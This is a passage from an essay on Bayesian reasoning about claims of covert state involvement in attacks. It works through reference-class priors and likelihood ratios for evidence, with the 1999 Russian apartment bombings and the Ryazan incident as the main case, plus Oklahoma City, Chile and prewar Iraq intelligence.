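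Officials spent that day praising the residents of Ryazan for preventing an attack, and the interior minister did the same at a meeting on 24 September. As the FSB's new director, Nikolai Patrushev, left that meeting, he told reporters that the incident had been an exercise and the sacks had contained sugar. The FSB later explained that it had been testing vigilance in several cities, and that the explosives test had gone wrong because the equipment was faulty or contaminated. So the FSB admits that its people planted the sacks. The dispute is about the contents of the sacks, which the FSB took away.

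Satter has other evidence. The superintendent of one of the Moscow buildings said that FSB officers had pressed him to identify Gochiyaev, whom he had never seen, as the man who rented the basement. Mikhail Trepashkin, a former FSB officer working as a lawyer for a victim's family, believed that the original police sketch showed an FSB agent. The authorities arrested him before he could present this in court. Two members of an independent commission on the bombings died in 2003, one shot and the other apparently poisoned. Satter accepts that there is no direct evidence of FSB responsibility, but says this is only because the government has concealed it.

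Satter also points out that Gennady Seleznev, the speaker of the Russian parliament, announced an explosion at an apartment house in Volgodonsk three days before the bombing there. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Putin*, a reader suggests that Seleznev meant a small, unrelated explosion in the city on 12 September. Seleznev told a newspaper that he had meant a gangland explosion on 15 September, but he made the announcement on the 13th, so he could not have known about that one either. If the reader's date is right, the announcement is very weak evidence that he knew about the bombing in advance. Checking local newspapers from that week should settle the date.

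Another reader on the same page summarises why Philip Short, a biographer of Putin, doubts that the FSB was responsible. Short says that Soviet and Russian security services held drills like the one in Ryazan. He also argues that if the FSB had planted the bombs, insurgents such as Basayev must have lied about them to help Putin. That argument is weak, because Basayev and Khattab denied responsibility in September 1999, in statements that a reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes. Their denials don't clear them, since guilty militants might also have denied killing 300 civilians.

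Meduza criticizes both sides. It reports that barely anyone believed the FSB's story about the sugar, but it also says that *Blowing Up Russia*, the 2002 book that made the case against the FSB, has all the hallmarks of a conspiracy theory. The historian Yuri Felshtinsky wrote the book with Alexander Litvinenko, a former FSB officer. Boris Berezovsky, a tycoon who had fallen out with Putin, paid to promote it. Felshtinsky and Litvinenko said they had a letter in which two suspects accused the FSB, and a video of Gochiyaev. Nobody has independently authenticated the letter, and nobody else has seen the video.

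### Priors from different classes

The rates in this comparison are invented, to show how much the choice of class matters.

Bombings of civilians during an insurgency are a large class, which includes a 1996 explosion that killed 68 people at an apartment building in Kaspiysk, Dagestan, and was blamed on Chechen rebels. If governments secretly carried out 1% of these attacks, a count of known government attacks would give a lower figure, because researchers would attribute successfully staged bombings to the insurgents.

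Suppose the rate of covert state involvement is 10% for attacks that helped a leader gain or keep power. This class is harder to define fairly. Voters often rally behind a leader after an attack, whoever carried it out, so the class has to include every attack that had this effect, not only those that aroused suspicion. The benefit to the leader is also the motive, so someone who starts from this class shouldn't count the motive again as evidence.

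Proven false flags, meaning operations that a government disguised as someone else's work, can't supply a prior, because a class made up of them is 100% false flags by definition. In 1931 Japanese officers blew up a section of railway near Mukden and blamed the Chinese, and in 1939 SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz. These cases show that governments sometimes stage attacks, so the prior for 1999 should not be zero.

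Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over another class. One likened the theory about the FSB to the claim that the 9/11 attacks were "an inside job". That makes the class something like "claims that a government massacred its own citizens", and its rate is presumably very low. Another reader objected that there was much more circumstantial evidence against Putin, and that people in Russia could arrange a murder with less fear of the courts or the press. Only the point about courts and the press is a reason to choose a different class. The circumstantial evidence should enter later, through the likelihood ratio. Suppose the rate is 4% for attacks on civilians in countries with weak courts and powerful security services.

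Suppose also that all the evidence specific to 1999, including the convictions and Ryazan, is ten times (another invented figure) as probable if the FSB was responsible as it is if the FSB was not.

| Reference class | Illustrative prior | Posterior with a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombings of civilians during an insurgency | 1% | 9% |
| Attacks on civilians where courts are weak and security services powerful | 4% | 29% |
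| Attacks that helped a leader gain or keep power | 10% | 53% |

The choice of class alone can therefore move the conclusion from "very probably not the FSB" to roughly even chances.

### How narrow the class should be

Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, recommended using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, quotes this advice and mostly agrees with it. Cases in a narrow class resemble the new one more closely, but there are fewer of them. If a state was behind 40 of 100 similar attacks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 31% to 50%, but if it was behind 2 of 5, the interval is 12% to 77%.

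Someone who keeps adding details to the description of a case will eventually have no past cases to compare it with. *Multitudinous outside views*, a blog post by an experienced forecaster, illustrates this by asking how long Kim Jong-un will live. We could compare him with North Korean men of his age, his relatives or other dictators. But if we count only dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, Kim is the only one. Likewise, "apartment bombings in Russia within six weeks of an FSB director becoming prime minister" describes only the bombings of 1999.

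Franklin therefore qualifies Reichenbach's advice by saying that we should narrow a class only by features that are relevant to the outcome. A feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome and other features don't already provide the same information. For example, the number of bathrooms in a house helps predict its price, but the street number usually doesn't. For the apartment bombings, the strength of the courts may be relevant, but the month presumably isn't. We can learn which features are relevant from data or background knowledge, but people can dispute the background knowledge.

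Sometimes too few cases share all the relevant features, and the broader classes give different rates. In an example Franklin borrows, Jones is a Texan and a philosopher, 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and we have no figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin thinks the problem of combining the two rates is unsolved and any combined figure is unreliable. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues instead that we can often reach a reasonable and informative conclusion without data on the overlap. The apartment bombings pose the same difficulty, because few attacks both took place during an insurgency and helped a new leader to power.

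The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem remains even if we treat a probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency, and that every account of probability that gives real guidance faces some version of it. Suppose someone has a 10% degree of belief in FSB responsibility before considering the evidence. If she bases that on how similar attacks turned out, she has chosen a class. If she bases it on nothing, it is hard to see why anyone should act on it. Hájek accepts that we can always state a probability relative to a class, such as 1% given that the event was a bombing during an insurgency. But we still have to decide which of these conditional probabilities to use.

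*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) proposes a practical way to choose a reference class. Cheng was concerned with trials in which each side picks the class that suits it. For example, a cancer patient suing over a chemical spill will compare herself with women who have no family history of cancer, while the company will compare her with smokers. Statisticians face a similar choice when they fit a curve to data. A curve that is too simple misses the pattern, while one that is too complicated follows random noise and predicts new data badly. Cheng argues that a class can be too broad or too narrow in the same way, so the criteria statisticians use to select models can also be used to select classes.

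One such criterion, which Cheng recommends in the full essay, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), is Akaike's:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates we estimate, and L is the probability of the observed data given those rates. The model with the lower score is better. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators have solved 100 bombings and found a government behind five. Twenty of the 100 came shortly before an election, and we want to know whether to treat those as a separate class. If governments were behind two of the 20 and three of the other 80, a single rate for all the bombings scores 41.7 and separate rates score 42.6, so we should keep one class and use 5%. If governments were behind four of the 20 and one of the other 80, separate rates score 34.8, so we should split the class and use 20% for a bombing shortly before an election.

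Cheng acknowledges that this method can only compare the proposed classes and can't find the best possible one, though a comparison is often all a court needs. Historians arguing about the apartment bombings would first have to agree on a list of past attacks and on who carried out each one. The criterion also works badly if people design their classes after seeing the data or try too many of them, as *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* warns about statistical models in general.

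The problem is less serious for organisations that make thousands of predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models for predicting which patients will be readmitted, and they often disagree. It can find the patients to whom one model gives a much higher risk than the other, then check how many are readmitted. The two models' average predictions for that group can't both be right, so the hospital can correct whichever is wrong and repeat this until they rarely disagree. This can take tens of thousands of records, and O'Rourke's list has only 64 covert operations. Even with enough data, the models may still disagree about one patient. The question of who bombed the apartment buildings is also a single case, and there is no agreed answer to check a prediction against.

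### Events and allegations

The rate of covert state involvement will usually differ between bombings in general and bombings for which someone blamed the government. Suppose governments secretly carried out ten of 1,000 bombings, and people accused the government in 100 of the 1,000, including eight of those ten. The rate is 1% for all the bombings and 8% for the ones that led to an accusation.

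Both rates are correct, but the 8% already takes the accusation into account. An accusation follows 80% of the staged bombings and about 9% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is about 8.6, which raises the prior from 1% to 8%. Someone who starts at 8% and then counts the accusation again will reach 43%.

The same mistake is easy to make with the apartment bombings. Meduza reports that at first neither investigators nor the public seriously considered anyone but militants from the Caucasus, and that the theory about the FSB grew out of the Ryazan incident. If accusations in other cases also tend to follow suspicious incidents, a prior based on accusations already takes such incidents into account. Ryazan should then raise the estimate only if it is more incriminating than the incidents that usually lead people to accuse a government. If we start from all bombings instead, we can give Ryazan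 its full weight.

### Classes that favour one answer

People who choose a class informally usually start with the cases they remember. Satter compares the apartment bombings with the 1933 burning of the Reichstag, the German parliament, which the Nazis used as an excuse to suppress their opponents. Historians still disagree about who started that fire. Even if the Nazis did, it is famous because of its enormous consequences, and few people remember the many attacks that no government staged. A reader of *Multitudinous outside views* similarly argues that the classes a forecaster thinks of depend on past experience, so the forecaster should be less confident in any average of them.

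Other classes mislead because someone chose them after seeing the evidence. A critic of the FSB might compare the 1999 bombings with other bombing campaigns in which security officers planted a suspicious device. A defender might choose attacks for which courts convicted Islamist militants. Each class makes its author's conclusion look probable because it already includes that side's strongest evidence. If the critic then cites Ryazan, or the defender cites the convictions, they count the same evidence twice.

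People can also use a government's reputation in place of a reference class. Meduza reports that many Russians, including Sergei Smirnov, editor of the news site Mediazona, now find the theory about the FSB more plausible than they did 25 years ago. They reason that they have since learned much more about how the FSB works. That is relevant, but to get a base rate we would have to count the attacks in Russia that the FSB had nothing to do with as well as any that it carried out. We would also have to count different kinds of act separately, because a service that murders its critics may still be unwilling to blow up random families. The same applies to blaming the CIA for a coup because of what it did in Guatemala.

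An argument from reputation can also be circular. Borenstein notes in *Necropolitics and the War at Home* that historians and journalists who considered Putin's rule authoritarian long before 2014 have cited the apartment bombings to support that view. If the bombings helped give the FSB its reputation, that part of the reputation can't count as evidence that the FSB carried them out.

Rates also change over time. In 1999 the FSB was a fairly new agency in a chaotic state with competitive elections. Its record under Putin, or the KGB's record under Soviet rule, may not show how likely it was to stage an attack that September. Defenders of the official account have a similar problem if they count attacks by militants from the North Caucasus after 1999. Those attacks took place during or after a war that the apartment bombings helped to start, so counting them may overstate how likely militants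 were to bomb Moscow before it. Using only attacks from the 1990s would avoid both problems but leave fewer cases.

It is also easy to invent a rule that fits every known case. Someone might propose that governments stage attacks when an unpopular president needs a successor and a war is about to begin. Those conditions describe Russia in 1999 very well, but the match is weak evidence unless the person has also looked for attacks in similar conditions that no government staged. With few cases, some rule will often fit by chance. Suppose we have six past attacks, three staged and three not. An irrelevant feature that is as likely to be present as absent in each case has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If we try 30 such features, the chance that at least one will do so is about 61%.

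### Fixing, averaging and adjusting the classes

The best protection against a biased reference class is to choose it before looking at the disputed evidence. For the apartment bombings, that means using only what people knew on 17 September 1999, when there had been four explosions, there was fighting in Dagestan, and Russia had a new prime minister. The researcher should write down which past attacks count, what level of state involvement counts, and how to treat unsolved cases. Someone who already knows about Ryazan could ask a colleague who has never heard of the case to choose the class, or use a list of attacks compiled for a different purpose.

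If several classes still seem reasonable, we can average them. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several reference classes and weighting each by its relevance. Suppose we give a weight of 50% to bombings during an insurgency, 30% to attacks where courts are weak, and 20% to attacks that helped a leader. The prior is then

0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.7%

With a likelihood ratio of 10, the posterior is about 28%. Without the weights, the average prior would be 5% and the posterior about 34%.

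The classes in an average should be reasonably distinct. Someone who includes bombings during an insurgency, bombings by Islamists and bombings in the Caucasus is counting many of the same attacks three times, which pulls the average towards the official account. Even with distinct classes, the weights are a matter of judgment. *Multitudinous outside views* says that weights are better than nothing but prefers to start with what causes the event. If we knew, for instance, that security services stage attacks mainly when their own leaders are about to lose power, we would have a good reason to give one class more weight than another.

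People can reasonably disagree about the weights, so we should report the range as well as the average. In this example the prior is 3.7%, with a range of 1% to 10%, and the posterior is 28%, with a range of 9% to 53%. A reader who sees only the 28% won't know that another reasonable choice of class would have made FSB responsibility about as likely as not. Some people conclude from ranges this wide that nobody should assign a prior at all.

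A different method is useful when a narrow class is relevant but very small. We can pull its rate towards the rate of a broader class by adding imaginary cases, as with the five bombings of radio transmitters. If a state was behind k of the n cases in the narrow class, the broad rate is r, and we add w imaginary cases, the estimate is

(k + w × r) / (n + w)

Suppose investigators have solved five bombings in one region and found a state behind two of them, while the worldwide rate of state involvement is 5%. The local cases alone give an estimate of 40%. If we give the worldwide rate a weight of 20 cases, the estimate is (2 + 20 × 0.05) / (5 + 20), or 12%. If investigators had instead solved 50 bombings in the region and found a state behind 20, the local rate would still be 40%, but the same formula would give 30%.

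The weight should depend on how much the rate varies between regions. In the standard version of this model, a weight of 20 is appropriate if regional rates typically differ from the worldwide 5% by about five percentage points. If they typically differ by about nine points, the weight should be 5, and two state bombings out of five would give an estimate of 22.5%. If they typically differ by about two points, the weight should be about 100, and the estimate would be 6.7%.

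## How much each kind of evidence should shift the estimate

Two people who agree on a prior can still disagree about how far a leaked memo or a government's silence should move it. The likelihood ratio of a leaked memo is a matter of judgment, because nobody can measure it the way doctors measure the strength of a medical test, by giving it to thousands of patients and counting the errors. Political scientists who study single events face the same difficulty, and some have worked out how to make these judgments less arbitrary.

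### Estimating a likelihood ratio

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives detailed instructions for weighing evidence. Process tracing means explaining one event by comparing rival explanations with detailed evidence about how it came about. The researcher states the rival explanations and estimates how likely the evidence would be if each one were true. Dividing one of these probabilities by another gives the likelihood ratio between two explanations.

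Fairfield and Charman insist on naming the rival explanations, because "someone else did it" covers very different possibilities. Suppose detectives find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is weak evidence against A if the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken it to frame A, but strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger who had no way of getting it.

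*Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of *Integrated Inferences*, argues that "guilty" and "not guilty" are enough, which is logically correct because together they cover every possibility. The chapter also accepts that it can help to think about who else might be guilty. We have to do this to estimate how probable the glove is if A is innocent, and we can then take a weighted average over the rivals.

With invented figures, suppose the chance of finding the glove is 30% if A is the killer, 15% if the ex-spouse is, and 0.1% if a stranger is. The ratio is 2 against the ex-spouse and 300 against the stranger. If A is innocent, suppose a stranger is nine times as likely as the ex-spouse to be the killer. The probability of the glove given A's innocence is then

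0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.59%

and the overall ratio is about 19. A one-in-ten chance that the killer is someone who might frame A has reduced it from 300 to 19. In a bombing, the glove might be a foreign-made detonator and the ex-spouse a rival government.

If the evidence is a statement, Fairfield and Charman ask how likely this particular source was to make it under each explanation. They don't start by judging the source's general reliability, because an official may have strong reasons to be honest if one explanation is true and to lie if another is.

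They tried the method on a Chilean tax reform. In 2005 Chile's Congress abolished a tax break for shareholders in the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition, which had a majority in the Senate, had resisted this for years but voted for it. Fairfield's explanation was that President Ricardo Lagos had cornered the opposition. Its presidential candidate, Joaquín Lavín, had been blaming the government for inequality, so Lagos publicly challenged him to help abolish the tax break. A rival explanation was that Chile's stable institutions encourage parties to compromise.

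A right-wing deputy told Fairfield that the opposition had accepted something it would usually have refused "so as not to harm the presidential option". Fairfield and Charman put the chance of hearing this at only 5% even if Fairfield's explanation was right, because it was embarrassing for the deputy's party. They put the chance at 0.005% if the real reason was Chile's institutions, since the deputy would hardly invent an embarrassing story. By their estimates, the statement was 1,000 times as likely if Fairfield was right.

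Another right-wing deputy said only that Lavín agreed with the proposal and the party therefore supported it. Fairfield and Charman put the chance of hearing that at about 50% under every explanation, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The bland answer therefore doesn't help to choose between the explanations, even though it was ten times as likely as the frank one if Fairfield was right.

Few people can tell by intuition whether a probability is 0.005% or 0.05%. Fairfield and Charman therefore first estimated how probable each item of evidence was under the explanation that fitted it best. They then judged how many times less likely the item was under each rival explanation, and calculated the tiny probabilities from those ratios. They admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary and can make vague judgments look precise. As a check, they asked what would happen if their lowest probabilities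 were 50 times higher. That would cut the ratio for the frank deputy from 1,000 to 20.

The lower figure seems more realistic. A probability of 0.005% means only one such deputy in 20,000 would give this account if it were wrong. Politicians surely misremember, or repeat what they read in a newspaper, more often than that. Likewise, in evidence about covert operations, if a source has a 1% chance of making a particular statement when the claim is false, the statement's likelihood ratio can't be higher than 100, however damning it sounds.

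### Typical strengths

Nobody has measured these ratios over a large number of solved cases, so the following ranges are rough judgments. They apply to the claim that a particular state at least gave material help. Individual pieces of evidence can fall outside them.

| Evidence | Plausible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Official denial | 0.8 to 1 |
| Motive | 1 to 3 |
| Capability | 1 to 4 |
| Secrecy after the event | 1 to 4 |
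| Unexplained anomaly | 1 to 5 |
| Anonymous official briefing | 1.5 to 5 |
| Published intelligence assessment | 2 to 10 |
| Physical trace | 3 to 50 |
| Internal document | 5 to 100 |
| Testimony against interest | 10 to 200 |

### Denials, motives and capabilities

A government's denial should barely shift the estimate, because governments almost always deny involvement whether or not they were responsible. Those that carried out a covert operation designed it to be deniable, and those that had nothing to do with the event deny it too. If 95% of guilty governments and 99% of innocent ones issue a denial, the likelihood ratio is 0.96, which lowers a prior of 20% to about 19%.

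If the remaining 5% of involved governments and 1% of uninvolved ones refuse to comment, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 5 and is stronger evidence than a denial. But this holds only for governments that normally answer such accusations. Some never comment on intelligence matters, so their silence has a ratio of about 1.

A denial is more informative if it includes a claim outsiders can check. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, gives the example of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. The North Korean government said he had died of a heart attack, but the cause was VX, a nerve agent. A guilty government is more likely than an innocent one to tell a false story, although an innocent one might repeat a convenient story without checking it.

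Motive is weak evidence because many parties usually have one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* lists several parties with a plausible motive for killing President Kennedy, including the American mafia, the Soviet secret service and Fidel Castro. Even if one of them was behind the murder, the others presumably had a motive and did not act on it.

Suppose outsiders can identify a motive for 95% of the states that carry out a certain kind of attack, and for 50% of the comparable states that had no part in it. Finding a motive then multiplies the odds of involvement by 1.9 (95% divided by 50%), and finding none multiplies them by 0.1 (5% divided by 50%), so the lack of an apparent motive should lower the estimate much more than a motive raises it. A motive is stronger evidence if few others share it and if it explains the timing of the attack. It adds nothing if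 the reference class already takes it into account.

Any state that carried out an attack was capable of it, so the likelihood ratio for evidence of capability depends on how many of the other suspects were capable too. If only a quarter were, the ratio is 4. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley 1999) discusses the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, for which Timothy McVeigh and a friend, Terry Nichols, built a truck bomb from fertiliser and fuel oil. A government could have built one too, but so could many other people, which makes capability weak evidence of state involvement in that case. If an attack needs a submarine, we can rule out nearly everyone except states, although we still won't know which state was responsible.

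### Secrecy and anomalies

Guilty governments withhold records, but innocent ones also do so to protect informers or hide incompetence. Keeley describes a theory that the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms was watching the Oklahoma City bombers, failed to stop them and then covered up its failure. He doesn't endorse the theory, but he points out that law-enforcement agencies have hidden such failures before.

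Secrecy is stronger evidence that a government has something to hide than of what it is hiding. Suppose a government would withhold its files in 90% of cases if it had directed an attack, 80% if it had only known about it in advance, and 40% if it had no connection with it. Withheld files then have a likelihood ratio of 2.25 for direction against no connection, but only about 1.1 for direction against foreknowledge.

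Secrecy is stronger evidence if a government departs from its usual practice, especially if it destroys records it would normally keep. Dentith mentions that the CIA inspector general's office deleted its only copy of a 6,700-page report on the agency's interrogation programme and called the deletion a clerical error. Deleting a report is more suspicious than classifying it, but clerical errors do happen. The FSB's removal of the sacks from Ryazan in 1999 is hard to weigh for a similar reason. An agency that had planted real explosives would want to remove the sacks, but so might one that routinely collected its equipment after an exercise.

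Anomalies are details that don't fit the accepted account of an event. Keeley calls them "errant data" and distinguishes details that the account fails to explain from details that contradict it. For the Oklahoma City bombing, the unexplained details include early news reports that the BATF had advance warning, and a claim that none of its staff were in the building. His example of a contradictory detail is McVeigh's getaway. A state trooper stopped McVeigh a little over an hour after the explosion because his car had no visible number plates, which seems absurdly careless for someone who had carefully planned a mass murder.

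Keeley argues that errant data alone are not a serious problem for an account, because some data are false and even the best possible theory would not fit them all. The claim about the BATF's staff is a good example, since BATF agent Luke Franey was in his ninth-floor office when the bomb went off.

Boudry (2022) points out in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* that big events also leave more anomalies because people record and examine them more closely. If investigators record 50 details, and each has an independent 2% chance of looking suspicious by coincidence, the chance that at least one will is 64%. With 500 details it is almost 100%. "Unanswered questions" about a major bombing are therefore hardly evidence of covert state involvement.

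People also tend to judge an anomaly only by how badly it fits the official account. Harris (2018), in *What's Epistemically Wrong with Conspiracy Theorising?*, thinks that the refusal to accept official accounts often comes from a similar fallacy, in which people reason that an account is probably false because a real detail would be improbable if it were true. But the detail may be just as improbable if the account is false. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a fleeing bomber would drive without number plates. In the BATF theory, McVeigh helped build the bomb but didn't know it had gone off. He would have had less reason to avoid the police, so we might put the chance at 4%. The missing plates then have a likelihood ratio of only 2, even though they are very surprising on the official account.

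Critics of conspiracy theories object to their reliance on errant data, meaning data that the official account contradicts or leaves unexplained. Dentith replies that every theory leaves some data unexplained, so pointing to errant data is not a sign of bad reasoning. Data that contradict an account are normally a good reason to reject it. The nerve agent, for example, was a good reason to reject the story that Kim Jong-nam had a heart attack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends looking at the errant data on both sides. The official account of Kennedy's assassination doesn't explain why some witnesses heard more than three shots, and some theories that blame the US government for the 9/11 attacks can't explain the video in which Osama bin Laden claims responsibility. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) adds that conspiracy theories rarely explain more of the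 data than their rivals do, because they have errant data of their own.

Keeley and Dentith are both right if we give each anomaly a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence. Most will have a ratio close to 1, and some will count against the accusation. An anomaly should get a higher ratio if the accusation predicted it before anyone looked, or if it would be nearly impossible were the official account true and it has survived attempts to check it. It should get a lower one if somebody found it by searching through thousands of details for anything odd.

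### Briefings and intelligence assessments

When a newspaper quotes an unnamed official who blames a foreign government, the evidence is that an official said this to a reporter. Officials brief reporters to share what they know, but also to pressure a rival or shift blame from their own side.

Fairfield and Charman considered similar testimony from Lagos and a finance ministry official, who both told Fairfield that the president's challenge had forced the opposition to give way. This account made the government look clever, so both informants might have given it even if it was wrong. Fairfield and Charman still gave it a ratio of 10, partly because Fairfield had good reason to trust her informants' judgment and had interviewed Lagos several times. Newspaper readers can't question an anonymous official or find out what the official had to gain, so they should use a much lower ratio.

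Dentith recommends staying agnostic about the weight of secret evidence unless public evidence supports it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld and other officials asked the public to trust what intelligence agencies had told their governments in private. A briefing is stronger evidence if the official gives details that reporters can confirm, or if the story harms the official's own government. Three officials from one government may all have read the same report, so their agreement adds little.

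A published intelligence assessment is usually better evidence, because the agency puts its name to it and suffers some embarrassment if it is wrong. But the agency's conclusion is a posterior, not a likelihood ratio. Suppose an agency initially thought there was a 20% chance that a state was responsible and raised this to 80% after examining the evidence. Its odds rose from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, so its evidence had a likelihood ratio of 16. A reader who started at 5% and trusted the agency completely should end at 46%. If she adopts the agency's 80%, she adopts its prior as well. Agencies seldom publish their priors, and agencies can be wrong or under political pressure, so the ratio a reader applies should usually be well below 16.

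The weight given to an agency's assessment should also depend on its stated confidence. American agencies use words such as "likely" for the probability of a conclusion, and "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence for the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. An agency can therefore judge with low confidence that a state was probably responsible, and such an assessment might have a likelihood ratio of 2 or less. A high-confidence assessment deserves a higher ratio but can still be wrong. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, but after the invasion inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

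An assessment is stronger if the agency publishes enough evidence for outsiders to test, and if agencies in countries with different interests independently reach the same conclusion. If the agency would have blamed the same government even after finding nothing, its assessment has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not shift the estimate.

### Traces, documents and admissions

Unless someone planted them, physical traces are often stronger evidence than official statements because they don't depend on anyone's honesty. Terrorists from the Middle East were the first suspects in the Oklahoma City bombing. But investigators then traced the wrecked truck to a body shop in Kansas, and within two days of the bombing they had identified Timothy McVeigh, who was already in jail because of a traffic stop.

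The strength of a physical trace as evidence depends on who else could have left it. A common commercial explosive might have a likelihood ratio of 1, while a component that only one country's army uses might have a ratio of 50. VX is much harder to obtain than a gun, so its use against Kim Jong-nam is strong evidence that a state was involved rather than a private killer. It isn't conclusive, because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made VX in the 1990s. The poison alone does little to distinguish between states that could have made it, so investigators need other evidence, such as the identity and movements of the people who delivered it.

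An internal document, such as the committee records Levin used for Thailand's 1969 election, can be stronger still, because officials writing to each other in secret have less reason to mislead. An authentic order or budget for an operation is close to proof, so its likelihood ratio depends mainly on the chance of a forgery or a misreading. If such a document would surface in 5% of cases where the state was guilty, and a convincing forgery would surface in 0.05% of cases where it was innocent, the ratio is 100.

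A document is weaker evidence if nobody can say where it came from, as with the unauthenticated letter that blames the FSB for the apartment bombings. Governments also forge documents, as the CIA did in Chile in 1971. A document is stronger evidence if investigators find the original in its proper file and it contains facts that a forger could not have known. Even a genuine document may prove only that the state knew about the event in advance.

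Testimony against interest is usually the strongest evidence, because people rarely make up stories that harm themselves or their own side. The CIA would have had no reason to admit arming Chilean plotters in 1970 if it hadn't done so, so its admission might have a likelihood ratio of 100 or more. The CIA also denies instigating the 1973 coup, but it would probably deny this whether or not it was true, so the denial has a ratio close to 1.

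The speaker's interests can be hard to work out. A former spy may want to sell a memoir, and a defector may need to please a new government. Alexander Litvinenko had been an FSB officer, but he was the agency's enemy by the time he accused it of the apartment bombings, so his accusation was not testimony against interest. Militant groups sometimes claim attacks they didn't carry out, and prisoners confess under torture. An admission is most convincing if the speaker was in a position to know, was free to keep quiet, and had something to lose by speaking. Such admissions are rare, so their absence is only weak evidence of innocence.

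### Putting the ratios together

Suppose the prior probability that a state was behind an explosion is 3%. The state has a motive but denies involvement, and officials of another government have given an anonymous briefing about it. Investigators then find part of a detonator that the state's army uses and few others can get.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
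|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 3 to 97 | 3% |
| Denial | 1 | 3 to 97 | 3% |
| Motive | 2 | 6 to 97 | 6% |
| Anonymous briefing | 3 | 18 to 97 | 16% |
| Detonator | 20 | 360 to 97 | 79% |

The detonator accounts for 63 of the 76 percentage points by which the estimate rises. Without it, the accusation would still probably be false. We can multiply the ratios like this only if the items are independent. If the officials were merely passing on news of the detonator, for example, the briefing would add nothing.

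The 63 points depend partly on the order of the evidence. If we had considered the detonator first, it would have raised the estimate from 3% to 38%, and the motive and the briefing would have done the rest. Fairfield and Charman recommend a scale that avoids this problem. It measures evidence in decibels, the unit for the loudness of sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Weights in decibels add instead of multiplying, so each piece of evidence contributes the same amount in any order. The denial contributes 0 decibels, the motive 3.0, the briefing 4.8 and the detonator 13.0, for a total of 20.8. By this measure, the detonator provides nearly two-thirds of the evidence.

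Investigating the detonator is therefore more useful than arguing about the motive. If we decided the motive was worthless as evidence and gave it a ratio of 1, the final estimate would fall from 79% to 65%. If we instead learned that the detonator was easier to get than we had thought, and lowered its ratio from 20 to 5, the estimate would fall from 79% to 48%.

We can also work backwards to find how strong the evidence must be to reach a given conclusion. The required likelihood ratio is the target odds divided by the prior odds.

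| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 5% | 19 | 171 |
| 20% | 4 | 36 |

Many weak items can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Seven items with a likelihood ratio of 2 have a combined ratio of 128, enough to raise a prior of 1% to 56%. But accusations often rest on only a few such items. A motive, official secrecy and an anonymous briefing, each at the top of its range, have a combined ratio of 60, which raises a prior of 1% to 38%.

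## When evidence overlaps, is planted or is missing

Seven items of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 combine to a ratio of 128 only if each of them adds something the others don't. In real accusations the items often overlap. Ten newspapers may report that a state was behind a bombing even though all ten got the story from the same anonymous official.

Suppose ten reports repeat one official's story, his word has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the prior is 1%. The story raises the probability to about 3%, and the number of reports doesn't change that because the official is the only source. Wrongly counting the reports as ten independent items would multiply the odds by 3 ten times, a factor of 59,049, and give a probability of 99.8%.

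To combine two items correctly, we take the ratio of the first and multiply it by the ratio the second has once we already know the first:

ratio of A and B together = ratio of A × (probability of B if the claim is true and A has appeared / probability of B if the claim is false and A has appeared)

If a second newspaper reprints the story without checking it, the reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. If the newspaper makes its own enquiries, and would repeat 80% of true stories and 50% of false ones, its report has a ratio of 1.6. Combined with the first report's ratio of 3, that gives 4.8. Treating the reports as independent, each with a ratio of 3, would wrongly give 9.

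Governments make this mistake too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports based on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who said that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories. He later admitted he had made it up. Physical evidence can overlap in the same way. A detonator and an explosive from the same army count for less than two independent clues if a thief could have sold both from one store.

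### Counting the same fact twice

An analyst who uses a motive to choose the reference class shouldn't count it again as evidence, and the error from doing so can be large. Suppose a state is behind 4% of all explosions at foreign arms depots, but 10% of those in countries with which it has a serious dispute. The dispute is the motive, and its likelihood ratio is about 2.7, because multiplying the odds by 2.7 raises the probability from 4% to 10%. An analyst who starts from 10% and then adds "and they had a motive" multiplies the odds by 2.7 again and gets 23%. The simplest precaution is to list every fact that defines the class and exclude those facts from the evidence.

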